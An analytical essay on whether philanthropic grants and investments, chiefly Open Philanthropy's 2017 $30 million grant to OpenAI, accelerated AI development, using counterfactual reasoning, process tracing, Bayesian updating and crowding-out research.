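# Estimating how much philanthropic grants accelerated AI

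## Early AI grants and the charge that they sped up AI

Since about 2010, a small group of donors and investors who feared that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm have funded laboratories that were building it. Several of these funders gave safety as a reason. Three of the laboratories, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, went on to lead the race to build more powerful systems, and critics now charge that money meant to make AI safer helped bring dangerous AI closer. Testing that charge means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the money, which people can only estimate.

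### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The grant at the centre of the dispute went to OpenAI, which in early 2017 was a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, little more than a year old. Open Philanthropy (2017), which mainly directs the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, recommended $30 million, in three yearly payments of $10 million. (The funder changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.) The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work, not only safety. It came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, who was to oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other board member.

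OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a general grant and a partnership, and in its published reasoning it justified the grant almost entirely by the partnership. It expected the "primary benefits" to come from working with OpenAI "rather than simply from contributing funding". Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, repeats the point in its summary of the grant. Open Philanthropy also expected the $30 million to do some good beyond securing a board seat. It thought general support for OpenAI was "likely beneficial on its own", and it knew that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art.

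Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI because it wanted to be close to one of the few industry groups that employed top researchers, advanced the technology and openly aimed at transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI seemed to it fairly likely to matter enormously and to have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the share of funding it was providing because OpenAI had other substantial sources of money.

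Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant by asking whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI was a positive force for reducing risk or was becoming one with the funder's help. It also planned to ask whether OpenAI was still among the leading groups in talent and in its chances of reaching transformative AI. A partner that fell behind would have been less useful, so the strategy depended on OpenAI staying near the front, whether or not the grant was what kept it there.

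The same document discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodei siblings later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic.

### The other early money

Critics usually name the OpenAI grant together with several early investments in other labs. Remmelt (2023) collected the main cases in a forum post, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, which asked readers what would have happened without the money. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Every case on the list except the OpenAI grant was an equity investment.

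| Funder | Lab | Form | Size and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | Grant, with a board seat | $30 million over three years, from 2017 |
| Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind | Investment for equity | Seed stage, before Google bought the lab in 2014 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic | Investment for equity | Led a $124 million round in 2021 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Anthropic | Investment for equity | Part of the same 2021 round |
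| FTX | Anthropic | Investment for equity, without votes | $500 million, after the first round |

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and has since become a large donor to AI safety. The figure for his 2021 round comes from Longterm Wiki's profile *Jaan Tallinn*. FTX was Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in 2022. Some investors on Remmelt's list were outside this circle of safety donors or at its edge. Elon Musk put seed money into DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, into Anthropic.

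Whether a lab receives a grant or an investment matters less for acceleration than one might expect. A company can hire researchers and rent computers with money from selling new shares, just as a non-profit can with a grant. But an investor has a personal interest in the lab's success and may earn a great deal from it, which would leave the investor with more to donate. Open Philanthropy received no shares for its grant to OpenAI.

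### The charge and the reply

The charge is that the money strengthened labs that then built powerful systems sooner, causing rivals to hurry and the world to lose time it needed to prepare. Nick Laing made this case in the discussion under Remmelt's post. He complained that neither the official reasoning for the grant nor its defenders mentioned perhaps the most important danger, that the grant might have sped up the development of dangerous AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the head of Microsoft had talked of a race. Laing thought that if the grant had contributed even 0.001 percent to speeding up that race, it could have done far more harm than good.

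Recent critics make broader accusations. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, charges that effective altruism is now too entangled with the firms that build AI, and too willing to let machines take over from people. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of the early funders came from it or gave alongside it. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, criticizes the company itself, arguing that its trillion-dollar stock-market listing and the breakneck pace of the technology bring an AI apocalypse closer. To extend these accusations to a particular grant, a critic would also have to show that the money changed what the company did and that the company changed the pace of AI.

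Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which a commenter quoted under Remmelt's post. He conceded that, all else being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, but he did not think this was the only consideration. He said OpenAI had set some important precedents, and he guessed that it took the risks more seriously than the company that would otherwise have been doing similar work. He also said that much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he did not consider it one of the funder's worse grants.

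Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, went further in the same discussion and called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made. He argued that the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and that this influence had done good, such as by increasing the lab's emphasis on alignment. He said that if the grant made the race 0.001 percent faster and OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment, that was an "amazingly good trade", though he added that the true speed-up was probably much larger. But he thought the money mattered very little compared with the people. He guessed that staff with effective altruist motives at OpenAI had brought AI forward by six months to three years, and he did not think most of them were there because of the grant. Laing replied that if the speed-up was anything like that large, the grant looked even worse to him.

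Tallinn has defended his investments on other grounds. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have raised its first money elsewhere, and that he spends what he earns from AI on making it safer. He also admits that it is hard to know whether the net effect of such funding is good or bad.

### What "would have happened" means

The *counterfactual* for a grant is what would have happened if the funder had not made it and everything before it had been the same. For example, suppose a neighbour gives Ana a lift to work and she arrives at 9:00. In the counterfactual, everything is the same up to the point of the lift, but she takes the bus instead and arrives at 9:20.

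We can't observe what would have happened without the lift, so an estimate has to specify an alternative to compare with what did happen. This alternative is called the *baseline*, and the choice of baseline can determine the answer. If Ana would otherwise have taken the bus, the lift saved her 20 minutes. If a colleague was about to offer her a ride anyway, it saved her no time. If we use a baseline in which she stays at home, we wrongly credit the neighbour with her whole day's work. People often make this mistake when they assess grants.

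The customers only care when the shop opens, and Ben has a key too. If Ben gets in at 9:05, the shop opens just five minutes earlier because of the lift, even though the lift saved Ana 20 minutes.

For AI, the opening of the shop corresponds to reaching some level of *capabilities*, researchers' term for what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safe or controllable they are. *Acceleration* means reaching that level earlier than in the baseline, and the *time gained* is how much earlier, in days, weeks or months. "Gained" is not meant as approval, since earlier capabilities leave less time for safety work.

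These distinctions help with Karnofsky's defence, which uses two baselines. When he defends OpenAI, he compares the actual world with one in which OpenAI doesn't exist and another, less careful company does similar work. The grant should be compared with a world in which OpenAI exists in March 2017, with the same staff, plans and other donors, but without Open Philanthropy's money or its representative on the board. Karnofsky keeps the two baselines apart and calls the grant "a completely different thing". Many of his critics and some of his defenders confuse them, blaming the grant for everything OpenAI has done since or crediting it with all of OpenAI's good deeds. They tacitly assume that OpenAI would not have existed without the grant.

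### Effect, value and blame

People who argue about the grant tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence: what the grant changed, whether the change was good, and whether anyone deserves blame for it.

What the grant changed is a question of cause and effect, and the answer doesn't depend on whether people would welcome AI coming sooner.

Whether the change was good depends on how one views faster progress and on what else the grant brought about. Laing and Greenblatt would disagree here even if they knew the correct figures. Greenblatt would happily accept a tiny speed-up in exchange for a 5 percent greater focus on alignment. Laing's instinct was that a speed-up of 0.1 percent would do more harm than the extra focus would do good, although he said that a decent argument could change his mind. As an illustration, 0.1 percent of ten years of progress is a little under four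 days, and 0.001 percent is about 53 minutes. Greenblatt's lower guess for the effect of the people at OpenAI, six months, is 5 percent of the same ten years, or five thousand times Laing's 0.001 percent. With guesses this far apart, it is hard to tell how much of a disagreement is about values and how much is about the size of the speed-up.

Blame depends on what the funder could have known in March 2017, how carefully it looked, and what it hoped to do. The grant's effect is a separate question, because a careless grant may change nothing and a careful one may still turn out badly. The shared house and the engagement are relevant to blame because they give some reason to question how independent the funder's judgement was, but they don't help estimate whether AI arrived a day or a month sooner.

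### The chain from a grant to the pace of AI

A grant can speed up a field only indirectly, through the grantee's work. An estimate has to account for how much the grant added to the grantee's resources, how much those resources sped up the grantee's progress, and how much that progress sped up the field.

A grant increases a lab's resources only by the amount the lab would not otherwise have had, so any part that other donors would have supplied doesn't count. The effect on the lab's progress then depends on what the extra money or people did. Ten million dollars a year may let a lab start an important project sooner, or it may pay for work that leads nowhere. Finally, a lab's progress may speed up the field by less than it speeds up the lab. If another lab was close behind, reaching a result months earlier may bring the field forward by only days.

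This example uses invented numbers to show how the steps combine. Suppose that other donors would have supplied half of the $30 million, that the remaining $15 million brought OpenAI's results forward by 20 days, and that the field moved forward one day for every four that OpenAI gained. The field then gains five days. If other donors would instead have supplied nine-tenths, the remainder is $3 million. Assuming the effect shrinks in proportion, OpenAI gains four days and the field gains one, so changing only the first guess cuts the estimate by four-fifths.

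The last step can also make the field's gain larger than a simple comparison of arrival times would suggest. If Ben hears that Ana has started opening early, he may set out earlier himself. Labs likewise copy one another's methods and hurry when a rival gets ahead, so one lab's progress can speed up the others. Laing's worry about a race depends on this part of the chain.

The grant could also have affected OpenAI's progress in ways other than funding. Greenblatt thought the main possible harm of the grant was that it implicitly endorsed OpenAI, which led people who cared about safety to take jobs there. An estimate that counts only dollars leaves out their labor. It also leaves out anything Karnofsky did from his board seat to make the lab more cautious, which may have slowed it down.

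## Stating the claim and finding evidence for it

The claim "the grant accelerated AI" is too vague to test. The grant combined several things, "AI" could mean OpenAI or the whole field, and the claim includes no point of comparison.

### Splitting the grant into parts

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, a board member, and a public endorsement. It also gave people worried about AI some encouragement to work there. Some of these contributions may have sped up AI development, and others may have slowed it.

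The effect of the money is the simplest part to assess. The money could pay for researchers and computers, so if it changed OpenAI's pace at all, it almost certainly sped OpenAI up.

The board seat could instead have slowed OpenAI down. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* describes a message to Elon Musk from his associate Shivon Zilis, who wrote that OpenAI's Sam Altman had told her Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit". Karnofsky had possibly offered more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit, without firmly committing, and Altman had suggested $100 million. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm anyway and raised billions through it. If it had stayed a non-profit, it would probably have grown more slowly, even with another $100 million. This evidence suggests that the seat slowed OpenAI only slightly, if it affected OpenAI's pace at all.

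The endorsement and encouragement worked through people's opinions of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy hoped that close involvement with a leading lab would make safety work more respectable and improve careers for talented people who wanted to do it. It also thought it could improve OpenAI's connections with groups focused on AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Recruits may have mattered a great deal. In a July 2017 email to Musk, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, OpenAI's research director Ilya Sutskever wrote that the lab was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". He wanted it to grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. If he was right, a few good researchers who joined because a safety funder had vouched for OpenAI could have sped it up more than several million dollars did.

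Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. An evaluator could use accounts and budgets as evidence about the money, and board minutes as evidence about the board seat. The evaluator would have to ask recruits when they applied, what else they had considered and whether the grant influenced them. The evaluator must also avoid counting the same recruit twice, under both endorsement and encouragement.

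### Choosing an outcome and a baseline

The grant could have affected whether OpenAI existed, how fast it moved, or how fast the field moved. One can compare the actual world with a world with no grant, a smaller grant, or the same money from someone else.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these choices matter. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that other donors would have replaced half of any missing money, and that the grant brought OpenAI's results forward by 20 days and the field's by five. Suppose also that Karnofsky's caution on the board delayed OpenAI by four days.

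| Baseline | Would OpenAI have existed anyway? | Effect on OpenAI | Effect on the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant and no seat | Yes | 16 days sooner | 4 days sooner |
| A $15 million grant with the same seat | Yes | 10 days sooner | 2.5 days sooner |
| $30 million from a donor who wanted no seat | Yes | 4 days later | 1 day later |

The grant and the assumptions are the same in every row, but the estimates range from a speed-up of 16 days to a slight delay. The first row is relevant to whether Open Philanthropy should have made the grant. The second would interest a funder who suspects it overpaid for the seat. The last row isolates the effect of the money coming from Open Philanthropy rather than from a donor with no interest in governing the lab.

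The charge against the funder concerns the first row. A testable version is that Open Philanthropy's money let OpenAI get results sooner than it would have without the grant, because OpenAI was otherwise short of cash. This is narrower than the original charge because it leaves out recruits and rival labs.

### Testing a claim about a single case

To find out whether a drug works, researchers compare patients who took it with similar patients who didn't. Economists have studied grants in a similar way, by comparing funded and unfunded applicants. But OpenAI was funded, and there was no equivalent unfunded organisation to compare it with. People who evaluate aid projects and government programmes often have the same problem, and they have developed ways to reason about a single case.

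One method is *contribution analysis*, which John Mayne, a former official in Canada's national audit office, summarised in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a short guide for managers of agricultural research. The evaluator first settles on a question of cause and effect, then writes down a *theory of change*, a step-by-step explanation of how the programme should have produced the result, with the assumptions behind each step. The evaluator next gathers existing evidence on every step and on other possible causes, and assembles it into an account that sceptics can challenge. The evaluator then looks for new evidence where the account is weakest, and revises it.

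Mayne thought it reasonable to infer that a programme had contributed if the theory behind it was plausible, the staff had carried out the planned activities, the expected chain of results had occurred, and the evaluator had accounted for other influences. For the OpenAI grant, the chain runs from extra money to faster progress, and the other influences include Musk's donations and cheap computing from Microsoft. In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million.

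Mayne also advised asking early whether a programme was big enough to have plausibly made an important difference. The OpenAI grant was easily big enough relative to the lab's own budget. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a summary of the lab's tax filings, lists spending of $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018. One yearly payment of $10 million equals 35 percent of the first figure and 19 percent of the second. The grant's effect on the whole field is much less certain. Mayne distinguished results that a programme influences directly from those it influences only through other people, where other causes can have more effect.

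*Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide from the evaluation consultancy Itad, says contribution analysis suits questions about the roles that different people and organisations played, but not questions about return on investment or attempts to establish attribution. The method could give us good reason to believe that the grant contributed to OpenAI's progress, but we can't use it to work out whether the grant sped up that progress by a day or a month.

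*Process tracing*, which scholars developed to explain historical events, gives more guidance on which evidence to look for. The investigator works like a detective, asking what traces each possible explanation would have left. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the evidence into four tests, of which two do most of the work:

- A *hoop test* looks for something that must be there if the claim is true. A claim that fails is finished. A claim that passes stays in the running, but so may its rivals.
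- A *smoking-gun test* looks for something that would be very hard to explain unless the claim were true. Finding it all but proves the claim. Not finding it weakens the claim only a little, since most murderers don't wait around with the gun.

A *straw in the wind* is evidence that favors one explanation but isn't strong enough to confirm it or rule out others. A *doubly decisive* test would confirm one explanation and eliminate the others, but BetterEvaluation, an online library of evaluation methods, notes that evaluators rarely get such evidence. Collier warned against treating the categories as rigid, and later work treats them as points on a scale.

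*Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) combines the two methods in an invented case. A project trains teachers to support girls better, and two years later the girls' test scores have risen. If the training was responsible, two hoop tests must be met. A good number of teachers must have received the training, and the girls can't be complaining widely about their teachers. The scores might instead have risen because a local garment factory closed and girls who used to work there had time to study. This explanation has its own hoop tests. The factory must have closed, it must have employed many girls, and they must have spent the freed time on something other than housework. If the factory is still open, the evaluator can drop this explanation.

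### Was OpenAI short of cash?

"Short of cash" can mean two things. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing to build AGI. The lab was far short of that, and $30 million would hardly have helped. But the claim about the grant holds only if OpenAI couldn't pay for the staff and computers it planned for the next year or two.

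The best hoop test would use OpenAI's budget and cash forecast from early 2017, with Open Philanthropy's money taken out. The claim passes if planned spending exceeded the cash in hand plus what other donors had firmly promised. If the forecast had enough money from other sources to cover every plan through the end of the grant, the claim fails, and anecdotes about thrift should not change that result, however many there are.

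The tax filings are a rougher substitute:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $50.0 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |

OpenAI began 2017 with net assets worth less than three months of spending at its 2016 rate. Without one $10 million payment in 2017, and with nothing else changed, the lab would have ended the year $2.9 million in the red. The claim therefore passes the hoop test, but the test is easy to pass. Net assets aren't the same as cash, and a lab with rich backers can run on small reserves if it expects them to provide more money. According to OpenAI, Musk promised to do this in 2015, writing of its planned funding, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". Whether he or others would have replaced Open Philanthropy's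 money is a separate dispute.

Conclusive evidence would have to show that the grant let OpenAI do something it could not otherwise have done. One example would be an email from whoever ran the budget explaining that the lab could confirm an order for computers, or a batch of job offers, only because Open Philanthropy's payment had arrived. A general complaint about money would not be enough, because people who run labs complain about money even when funding is good.

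Sutskever's July 2017 email falls well short of this. He wanted to expand from 600 graphics processors, the chips on which labs train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that they would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. He called funding "the biggest piece that's outside of our direct control". But OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman met Musk around then, and reported the next day that Musk had told them to "do what we need to do" about the processors. So four months after the grant, OpenAI had a billionaire willing to back a plan that cost more than a year's payment from Open Philanthropy. This is weak evidence, and it counts slightly against a shortage of money.

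On 20 September 2017, in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Musk told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman testified in 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against the company, that Musk had cut off quarterly donations of $5 million. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI was left with "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, some of it from Good Ventures, which paid for Open Philanthropy's grants.

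The shortage that Altman described began six months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant, so the funder can't have been responding to it in March 2017. This timing doesn't affect the claim, because two of the three yearly payments were still to come when the shortage began. The evidence for a shortage is better for 2018 than for the spring of 2017, and a search for conclusive evidence should start with the winter in between.

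Evaluators should also look for evidence against their claim. Befani, in *Practical solutions to common problems*, warns that they tend to look for evidence they hope to find and neglect tests that could undermine their theory. A critic who thinks the grant accelerated AI will want to find an email showing that OpenAI had run out of money, but should spend as long looking for one showing that its managers had more than they could sensibly spend.

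### How far a document should move an estimate

An evaluator can put numbers on these judgements with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The evaluator starts with a *prior*, the probability that the claim is true before looking at the new evidence. The evaluator also guesses how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false, though only the ratio of these two probabilities affects the result.

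Suppose the prior is 10 percent and the evidence is five times likelier if the claim is true. Imagine 100 labs in OpenAI's position. At 10 of them a grant really did relieve a shortage, and at 90 it didn't. If an email of a certain kind turns up at half of the 10 and a tenth of the 90, the evaluator will find it at 5 labs where the claim is true and 9 where it is false. The claim is true at 5 of these 14 labs, or about 36 percent. The same sum in odds is:

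1/9 × 5 = 5/9, which is a probability of 5/14, or about 36 percent.

This fairly good evidence has more than tripled the probability, but the claim is still more likely false than true. With a prior of 30 percent, the same email would raise the probability to 68 percent. When people disagree after reading the same document, it helps to know whether they started from different priors or interpreted the document differently.

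The next table applies the rule to the two tests, again with invented numbers and a prior of 10 percent.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Probability of the claim if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast with a gap before the grant (hoop) | 95% | 50% | 17% | 1% |
| An email naming a purchase the grant made possible (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8% |

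The "not found" column applies only if someone has searched properly. Failing to find an unreleased forecast is different from reading the forecast and seeing no gap in it.

A second piece of evidence adds much only if it is independent of the first. Two unrelated documents, each five times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, would raise the claim's probability from 10 percent to 74 percent. Two emails from Sutskever to Musk in the same week, asking for the same computers, deserve little more weight than one. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes how evaluators used this reasoning to judge a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. The numbers are still guesses, but writing them down makes it harder to treat a weak document as a strong one.

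### Which sources to trust

Budgets and tax filings are the first evidence to check, because managers need their budgets to be roughly right and an organisation that files a false tax return risks punishment. Tax filings are public but give only yearly totals, so an evaluator needs the internal budget to see plans, shortfalls and the conditions attached to money.

Emails written at the time come next. The people writing them didn't know how things would turn out, and in 2017 few of them were probably thinking about whether a particular grant sped up AI. But they were often trying to get something. Sutskever was writing to a donor about computers, so he had a reason to stress how much OpenAI needed them. Some emails are also hearsay. We know about Karnofsky's annoyance only from Zilis's account of what Altman told her.

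Most of these emails are public because Musk and OpenAI went to court, so each side had a reason to choose the ones that helped it. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses Musk of "grossly misrepresenting the written record", but OpenAI also has an interest in which parts people read. Neither side was trying to establish what Open Philanthropy's grant had changed. The absence of an email from the public record could mean that it doesn't exist or that it helped neither side.

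Later testimony is weaker evidence than the emails, even though witnesses are under oath and face hostile questions. Altman was describing events eight or nine years old in a case against his own company, and saying that Musk had left OpenAI with almost no money helped explain why it had needed a for-profit arm. According to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, Musk's lawyer opened by asking him about reports that he had consistently lied to colleagues, and Altman answered that he believed he was honest. An evaluator can check parts of his testimony without settling that dispute. The tax filing for 2018 lists contributions of $49.9 million, which matches the total he gave, but it is not enough to confirm that the lab was running "on a shoestring", as he put it.

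The recollections of funders and grantees, in interviews and online discussions, are the least reliable evidence, because nobody cross-examines them and both groups have reputations to protect. Karnofsky also has a more specific conflict of interest. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that has interviewed him on its podcast, told listeners that his wife is president of Anthropic and that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest financial supporter.

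Open Philanthropy's published case for its grant to OpenAI is good evidence of what the funder was willing to say, but weaker evidence of what either party privately thought the money would do. It dates from March 2017, which is in its favour, but Open Philanthropy wrote it for the public, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication. Open Philanthropy also wrote that explaining its full thinking about the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult".

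People are likely to make a statement that serves their interests whether or not it is true, and Befani and Mayne use the rule above to explain why such evidence is weak. Suppose a funder would tell an interviewer "our money made no difference to the pace" 90 percent of the time if that were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. The funder would then be only 1.5 times as likely to say it if it were true, so hearing it would raise a 10 percent prior that it is true to 14 percent. A statement that hurts the speaker deserves more weight. If Open Philanthropy's staff had written in 2018 that their payment had rescued a major training project, critics could rely on it far more than on the same claim from a rival lab.

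Confidentiality also distorts the record. Board members can't freely describe what happened in meetings, and OpenAI has asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it. People under such agreements may be free to praise the company but not to criticise it, which skews public accounts in its favour. If a former director would keep quiet whether or not the board seat had achieved anything, their silence has a likelihood ratio of one and shouldn't change the estimate. Assurances that the seat did a lot of good that nobody is allowed to describe shouldn't change it either, because outsiders can't check them and people who believed in the partnership would probably give them whether or not they were true.

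## Would other money have replaced the grant?

Even if OpenAI was short of cash in 2018, Open Philanthropy's grant may not have sped it up, because someone else might have provided the money instead. In that case, the grant mostly saved other donors money.

### Replacement rate and net addition

The *replacement rate* is the share of a grant that other sources would have supplied if the funder had not made it. The *net addition* is the rest:

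net addition = grant × (1 − replacement rate)

Suppose other sources would have replaced 80 percent of the $30 million. The grant would then have added a net $6 million ($30 million × 0.2).

Small errors in the estimated replacement rate matter most, proportionally, when the rate is high. Raising the estimate from 80 to 90 percent halves the net addition from $6 million to $3 million, while raising it from 10 to 20 percent only reduces it from $27 million to $24 million. People who agree that most of the money was replaceable can therefore still disagree by a factor of two or more about how much the grant added.

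The replacement rate can also be negative. If a $30 million grant draws in $6 million from donors who would otherwise not have given, the rate is minus 20 percent and the net addition is $36 million.

Counting the rich people who could have paid would overestimate the rate, because a great many people could have given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and hardly any of them did. A grant also leaves money with the donors who would otherwise have given, $24 million in the first example. If they put it into another AI lab, the grant does more for the field than its net addition to OpenAI suggests, but not if they spend it outside AI.

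### Late money and money with strings

Using a single replacement rate assumes that replacement money would have come on the same day and on the same terms as the grant. In that case, OpenAI would have done the same work at the same speed, and only who sat on its board would have been different.

Suppose instead that another donor would have supplied one of the $10 million payments, but nine months later. Measured over three years, the replacement rate is 100 percent and the net addition is zero. Yet OpenAI would have gone nine months without the researchers and computers that the money paid for. An evaluator can detect this delay by calculating the rate separately for each year or quarter.

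Investors can also provide money on time but require shares, board votes or rights to the lab's technology in return. Two later deals give an idea of the terms. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's original VC bet*, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla put $50 million into OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion after Musk withheld money, and sent his own investors a letter of apology because he knew the deal looked "foolhardy". At that valuation, $30 million would have bought about 3 percent of OpenAI's shares. In 2017 OpenAI had no for-profit arm and no product, so investors would probably have wanted more. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 came with tighter conditions. According to the judge's summary in Musk's lawsuit, in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Microsoft became OpenAI's only supplier of cloud computing and got the sole right to commercialise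 one of its models for a year.

Without the grant, a lab might have had to accept harder terms, such as selling shares early, but it might also have raised far more than the grant provided. In that case, the replacement rate is above 100 percent, and the grant slowed the lab down.

### What economists know about crowding out

Economists have studied a similar question about government grants. They use the term *crowding out* when a grant to a charity causes private donations to it to fall. If each dollar granted reduces donations by 75 cents, the replacement rate is 75 percent, because donors would have given those 75 cents without the grant.

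*Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) starts with donors who care only about how much a charity has to spend. If the government gives the charity a dollar, they give a dollar less, and crowding out is complete. Musk described himself as this kind of donor when he promised in 2015 to cover whatever others didn't provide. If he had kept that promise without conditions, the replacement rate for Open Philanthropy's grant would have been 100 percent. Most donors, however, enjoy giving or like others to see them give, so they reduce their own donations by less than the full amount of someone else's grant.

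Measuring how much grants displace donations is hard because good causes attract both at once. After a natural disaster, for example, both the public and the government give more to the Red Cross, which can make it look as if grants attract donations. In an early study that dealt with this problem, Abigail Payne found that each dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 50 cents. Andreoni and Payne later examined more than 8,000 American charities and found a reduction of about 75 cents, mostly because the charities cut back their fundraising. Many charities set a goal for the year and stop asking once they reach it.

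Andreoni and Payne then studied Canada, where the records distinguish more kinds of giving. *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada* used data on more than 6,000 charities over up to 15 years. Total crowding out was close to 100 percent, but direct gifts from individuals hardly changed. The charities received less from fundraising events and from other charities.

A British study suggests the opposite. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith looked at over 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants of more than £60,000, made between 2002 and 2005. A panel scored each application, and sometimes a charity with a slightly lower score won while a similar one lost. The researchers compared how the incomes of winners and losers changed. Winning raised a charity's total income, and there was some evidence that the grants attracted other income (crowding in), especially for charities with incomes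 below £1 million. The gain lasted well beyond the year of the award.

The last column of the table is an illustration of what each result would imply for a grant of OpenAI's size.

| Study | Crowding out | Net addition from $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, American non-profits | About 50% | $15 million |
| Andreoni and Payne, American charities | About 75% | $7.5 million |
| Andreoni and Payne, Canadian charities | Close to 100% | About zero |
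| Andreoni, Payne and Smith, British lottery grants | None, with some crowding in | $30 million or more |

None of these charities was much like OpenAI, a research lab with a handful of very rich backers who mostly knew one another, so I would not apply any of the percentages to it. The mechanism is more useful, because if grants crowd out donations mainly by leading charities to cut back on fundraising, an evaluator should ask whether OpenAI cut back after March 2017. It had little reason to in 2018, since it raised only half of its $100 million target.

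Andreoni also explains why grants can attract other money. When a charity needs a large sum for something new, donors hold back because they fear that it won't raise the full amount or that the plan is bad. A big early gift reassures them about both, and fundraisers try to collect about 30 percent of the target from a few large donors before they announce a campaign. Open Philanthropy's grant may have reassured donors who cared about safety, but OpenAI had famous backers from the day it opened, so the grant wasn't the first reassurance.

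### What donors promised and what they paid

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its donors had "committed $1 billion". In a court motion against Musk, OpenAI (2025) put the contributions it received from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, or 13% of that amount. The yearly figures from ProPublica add up to the same total. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore nearly a quarter of the donations OpenAI received in those five years.

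The gap doesn't prove that the donors would have refused to pay, because from 2019 OpenAI could sell stakes to investors and had less need to collect old pledges. But by the end of 2018, when it still relied on donations, it had received only $97 million.

Musk's own record is similar. In 2023 he wrote on X that he had donated $100 million, but under questioning at the trial in April 2026 he said he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms" (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). According to FindLaw's copy of the court order, the $38 million consisted of $12.7 million for rent, paid until September 2020, and quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. Subtracting the rent leaves about $25 million, enough for five quarterly gifts.

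Musk's gifts seem to have stopped earlier than his angry email of September 2017 would suggest. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) dates his $38 million from December 2015 to May 2017. Those dates can only be right for the gifts, since he kept paying rent after that. In an email that appears in The Verge's *We are now hearing about the pause in quarterly donations*, Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, wrote that a payment had been ready to go when he heard that funding was "on pause" until the founders agreed on a way forward. So Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, probably made his last quarterly gift about two months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant. Nothing suggests that the grant was why he stopped. He was fighting his co-founders over control of a planned for-profit company, in which he wanted a majority stake and four of seven board seats.

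This fight matters because replacement money might have come on worse terms. If OpenAI had had $10 million less in the autumn of 2017, the founders might have found it harder to refuse Musk then, or to refuse his later proposal to merge the lab into Tesla. The grant may have helped keep OpenAI independent of Musk, though nobody seems to have intended that. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have been slower under his control.

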